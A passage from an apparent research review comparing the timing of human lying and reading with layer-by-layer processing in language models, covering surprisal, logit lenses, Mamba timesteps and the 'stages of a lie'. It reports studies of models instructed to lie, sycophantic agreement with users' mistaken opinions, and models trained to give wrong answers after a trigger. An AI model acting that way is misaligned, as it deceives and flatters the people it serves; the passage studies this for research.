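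Earlier layers were better at predicting fast measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word (about 200 milliseconds). Later layers were better at predicting slower ones, such as the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. The contrast also held within a single set of stories. Surprisal computed with the logit lens from the first fifth of the layers improved predictions of ordinary reading times by 23.6 on the study's scale, compared with 7.1 for the last fifth. In the Maze task, where people choose which of two words continues the sentence, the improvement was 1.6 for the first fifth and 31.8 for the last.

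However, on another set of sentences, later layers better fitted both first-pass gaze and ordinary reading times. Kuribayashi and colleagues also couldn't confirm the link between speed and depth for other measures, including the time readers spend on a word when they return to it.

They suggest that early layers fit fast reading because both make limited use of context. If so, layers would correspond to how much context a prediction uses, and time would matter only because people can take in more context when they read slowly. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (Hayakawa and Saggion, 2026) describes a later study by Kuribayashi and others in which deeper layers better captured difficulty in sentences with challenging syntax. That also suggests that the best layer depends partly on the material.

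Hayakawa and Saggion partly replicated the original pattern with people reading English as a second language. Among readers with large vocabularies, the total time spent on a word matched deeper layers than the duration of the first look did in all 12 models, by an average of 5% of the model's depth. Among those with small vocabularies, this was true of 10 models, and the average difference was 3%. Hayakawa and Saggion warn that a deeper match doesn't imply greater mental effort and that layers don't necessarily correspond to stages of thought.

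*Probing for Reading Times* (Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues, 2026) predicted reading times in five languages from model activations. In English, early layers predicted first-look measures better than surprisal did, but generally not total reading time. In Greek, Hebrew, Russian and Turkish, surprisal and similar single-number measures often did as well as the activations or better. Brain recordings provide some support for the idea that models and people process language in a similar order. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models with the brain activity of people listening to an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses and deeper layers best matched later ones, but this correspondence depended on the model's size and how much context it had.

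These studies mostly ask which layers fit a measure across a whole text. A closer parallel to lying would be whether people take longer over a particular word when a model takes more layers to predict it. Riccio and Maturo (2026) test this in *The Depth of a Prediction* using a measure called resolution depth:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i v_i \, |s_i - s_{i-1}|}{\sum_i |s_i - s_{i-1}|}$$

Here $s_i$ is the word's surprisal after layer $i$, and $v_i$ is the position of the step from one layer to the next, as a fraction of the model's depth. For example, a four-layer model has steps centred at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If surprisal falls by 6 at the first step and by 2 at the last, $D$ is (0.125 × 6 + 0.875 × 2) / 8 = 0.31. With the two falls swapped, $D$ would be 0.69.

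Across eight collections of reading data and ten models, people read words with a high $D$ more slowly than equally surprising words with a low $D$. Adding $D$ improved predictions only 2.1% as much as adding final-layer surprisal to a basic model had. The improvement varied between collections, and when Riccio and Maturo treated the eight as a sample of all possible collections, the average improvement was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.37).

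Riccio and Maturo also tried two measures closer to a settling layer. One recorded the layer where the top-ranked token stopped changing, and the other recorded the layer where surprisal came close to its final value. Neither improved predictions of reading time by itself. Time to decision was among the measures that helped predict human difficulty in Hu and colleagues' tasks, but these comparable measures had no detectable link to reading time. The choice of lens also matters here, because Riccio and Maturo used published tuned lenses, which Belrose and colleagues' revised paper describes as severely undertrained.

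### Comparing the stages of a lie

Even if people and models go through similar steps when they lie, a model's layers might not correspond to milliseconds in a person. The table compares the steps psychologists have proposed with the evidence from models.

| Step or factor | People | Models | State of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth comes first | Seeing the true answer speeds up a lie | On true-or-false questions, truth and falsehood separate before the answer reverses | Tested: supported for instructed lies, contradicted for sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B |
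| Suppression of the truth | Evidence is inconclusive | The truth can remain readable in the last layer during a lie | Tested, but unresolved |
| Construction of the lie | Rehearsal reduces the delay | In one example, several false cities appear before the final choice | Largely untested |
| Number of possible lies | A second possible lie adds to the delay | Instructed lies have flatter predictions | Untested with the number varied |
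| Practice | Frequent lying reduces the delay | Training can make a model lie reliably | Untested for depth |

Sycophancy contradicts the first parallel because the user's opinion seems to stop the correct answer from taking a clear lead. The comparison may not be fair, though, since people who accept someone else's mistaken opinion aren't necessarily lying either.

Suppression is difficult to compare between people and models because conflict affects them differently. When a person has both a true and a false answer in mind, competition between them can delay the response. In a model, strong support for the true answer may reduce the false answer's lead in score, but it can't delay the output. The false answer could also score higher without any component lowering the true answer's score.

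The strongest apparent parallel between people and models is the effect of the number of possible lies, but in a model this effect need not involve deceit. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a second possible lie slowed people noticeably, and a third made little further difference. If a model divides its probability evenly among one, two or three false answers, its entropy is 0, 1 or 1.58 bits, so the second answer also adds more than the third. This pattern comes from choosing among equally good options, so it would also appear in an honest task, such as naming any colour except red.

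Questions with only one possible lie are therefore a better test of whether lying itself takes extra processing. People following instructions still took longer to lie than to tell the truth on these questions. For models, studies of true-or-false questions found no clear delay, so the parallel with people is weakest on the most informative questions, although the studies' methods could have missed a difference of a few layers.

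The effect of practice would be easy to test in models. A model's weights don't change during a conversation, so earlier lies can affect later ones only through the text, and training is closer to forming a habit. Asad and colleagues found that some models trained to give wrong answers after a trigger rated those answers as true, which resembles Williams and colleagues' suggestion that a practised liar may come close to forgetting the truth. Researchers could save copies of a model throughout such training and check whether the false answer is decided in earlier layers as the habit strengthens.

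### Other ways to measure a model's cost

A forward pass is more like a response under a strict deadline than one without a time limit. People who must answer at a fixed moment can't show difficulty by taking longer, but they can make more mistakes. The equivalent measure for a model would be how often it fails to do what the prompt asks.

The evidence on error rates is mixed. In Long and colleagues' tests, even Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which lied most reliably, failed more often when told to lie than when told to be truthful. But Campbell and colleagues chose prompts to make Llama-2-70b-chat lie reliably, and on three of the six topics it failed less often at lying than at telling the truth. The wording of the prompts may have caused this, for example by making the model more likely to say "False". A model can also fail to lie because it was trained to be honest or misunderstood the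 instruction. Mistral-7B almost never lied when told to, probably more because it didn't follow the instruction than because lying was difficult.

Written reasoning can be compared more directly with response time, because each additional token requires another forward pass. A model that writes 400 tokens before an honest answer and 600 before a lie uses more computation for the lie. The position of a commitment sentence doesn't measure this, since it is a percentage of the length of the reasoning. Longer reasoning might also reflect a wordier style, so a fair test would use the same questions and include an honest task that also requires an unusual answer. Even short answers can contain extra tokens. Llama-2-70b-chat often wrote filler before falsely calling a statement true, though the filler may not have helped it lie.

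Limiting the reasoning would be the equivalent of hurrying a person. Feng and colleagues' data on sycophancy allow a rough comparison, because the models answered factual questions both directly and after reasoning. When their counts are added up, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the user's opinion in 26% of cases when it answered directly and in 7% after reasoning. The rate fell from 15% to 11% in Gemma-2-9B and from 32% to 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, agreed more often after reasoning, so the evidence that haste makes models less honest is mixed. Some models may also agree because they take the user's opinion as evidence, and reasoning may then lead them to reconsider a judgment rather than resist a temptation to deceive.

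Another possible measure is how many components a lie depends on, such as the 12 attention heads that Huan and colleagues removed to stop most of Llama-3.1-8B's lies. If a lie requires those heads in addition to the ones that retrieve the truth, it is more complex than an honest answer, although the model runs all of the heads in both cases, so lying takes no extra computation. But other instructions may also require extra heads, so to measure how much complexity lying itself adds, researchers would have to compare the smallest set of heads needed for a lie with the smallest set needed to follow an equally complicated instruction to answer honestly.

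Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer, has an internal quantity that looks more like duration. Each of its layers keeps a running memory and updates it with every token, using a timestep that depends on the token. If part of the memory keeps 90% of its value over a timestep of 1, it keeps 0.9⁵, or 59%, over a timestep of 5, and the new token has more influence. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues, 2026) found that the timesteps of one layer explained 22% of the variation in reading times between words, compared with 21% for surprisal from GPT-2. The timesteps of some layers still helped explain reading times after controlling for GPT-2's surprisal.

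Even so, a longer timestep doesn't make Mamba do more calculations. It changes how much old information the layer keeps and how much new information it takes in. Yamamoto and colleagues studied ordinary reading, so whether the timesteps differ between honest and lying answers remains untested. A comparison would need the same tokens just before both kinds of answer, because the timesteps also vary with syntax and a word's position in the sentence.
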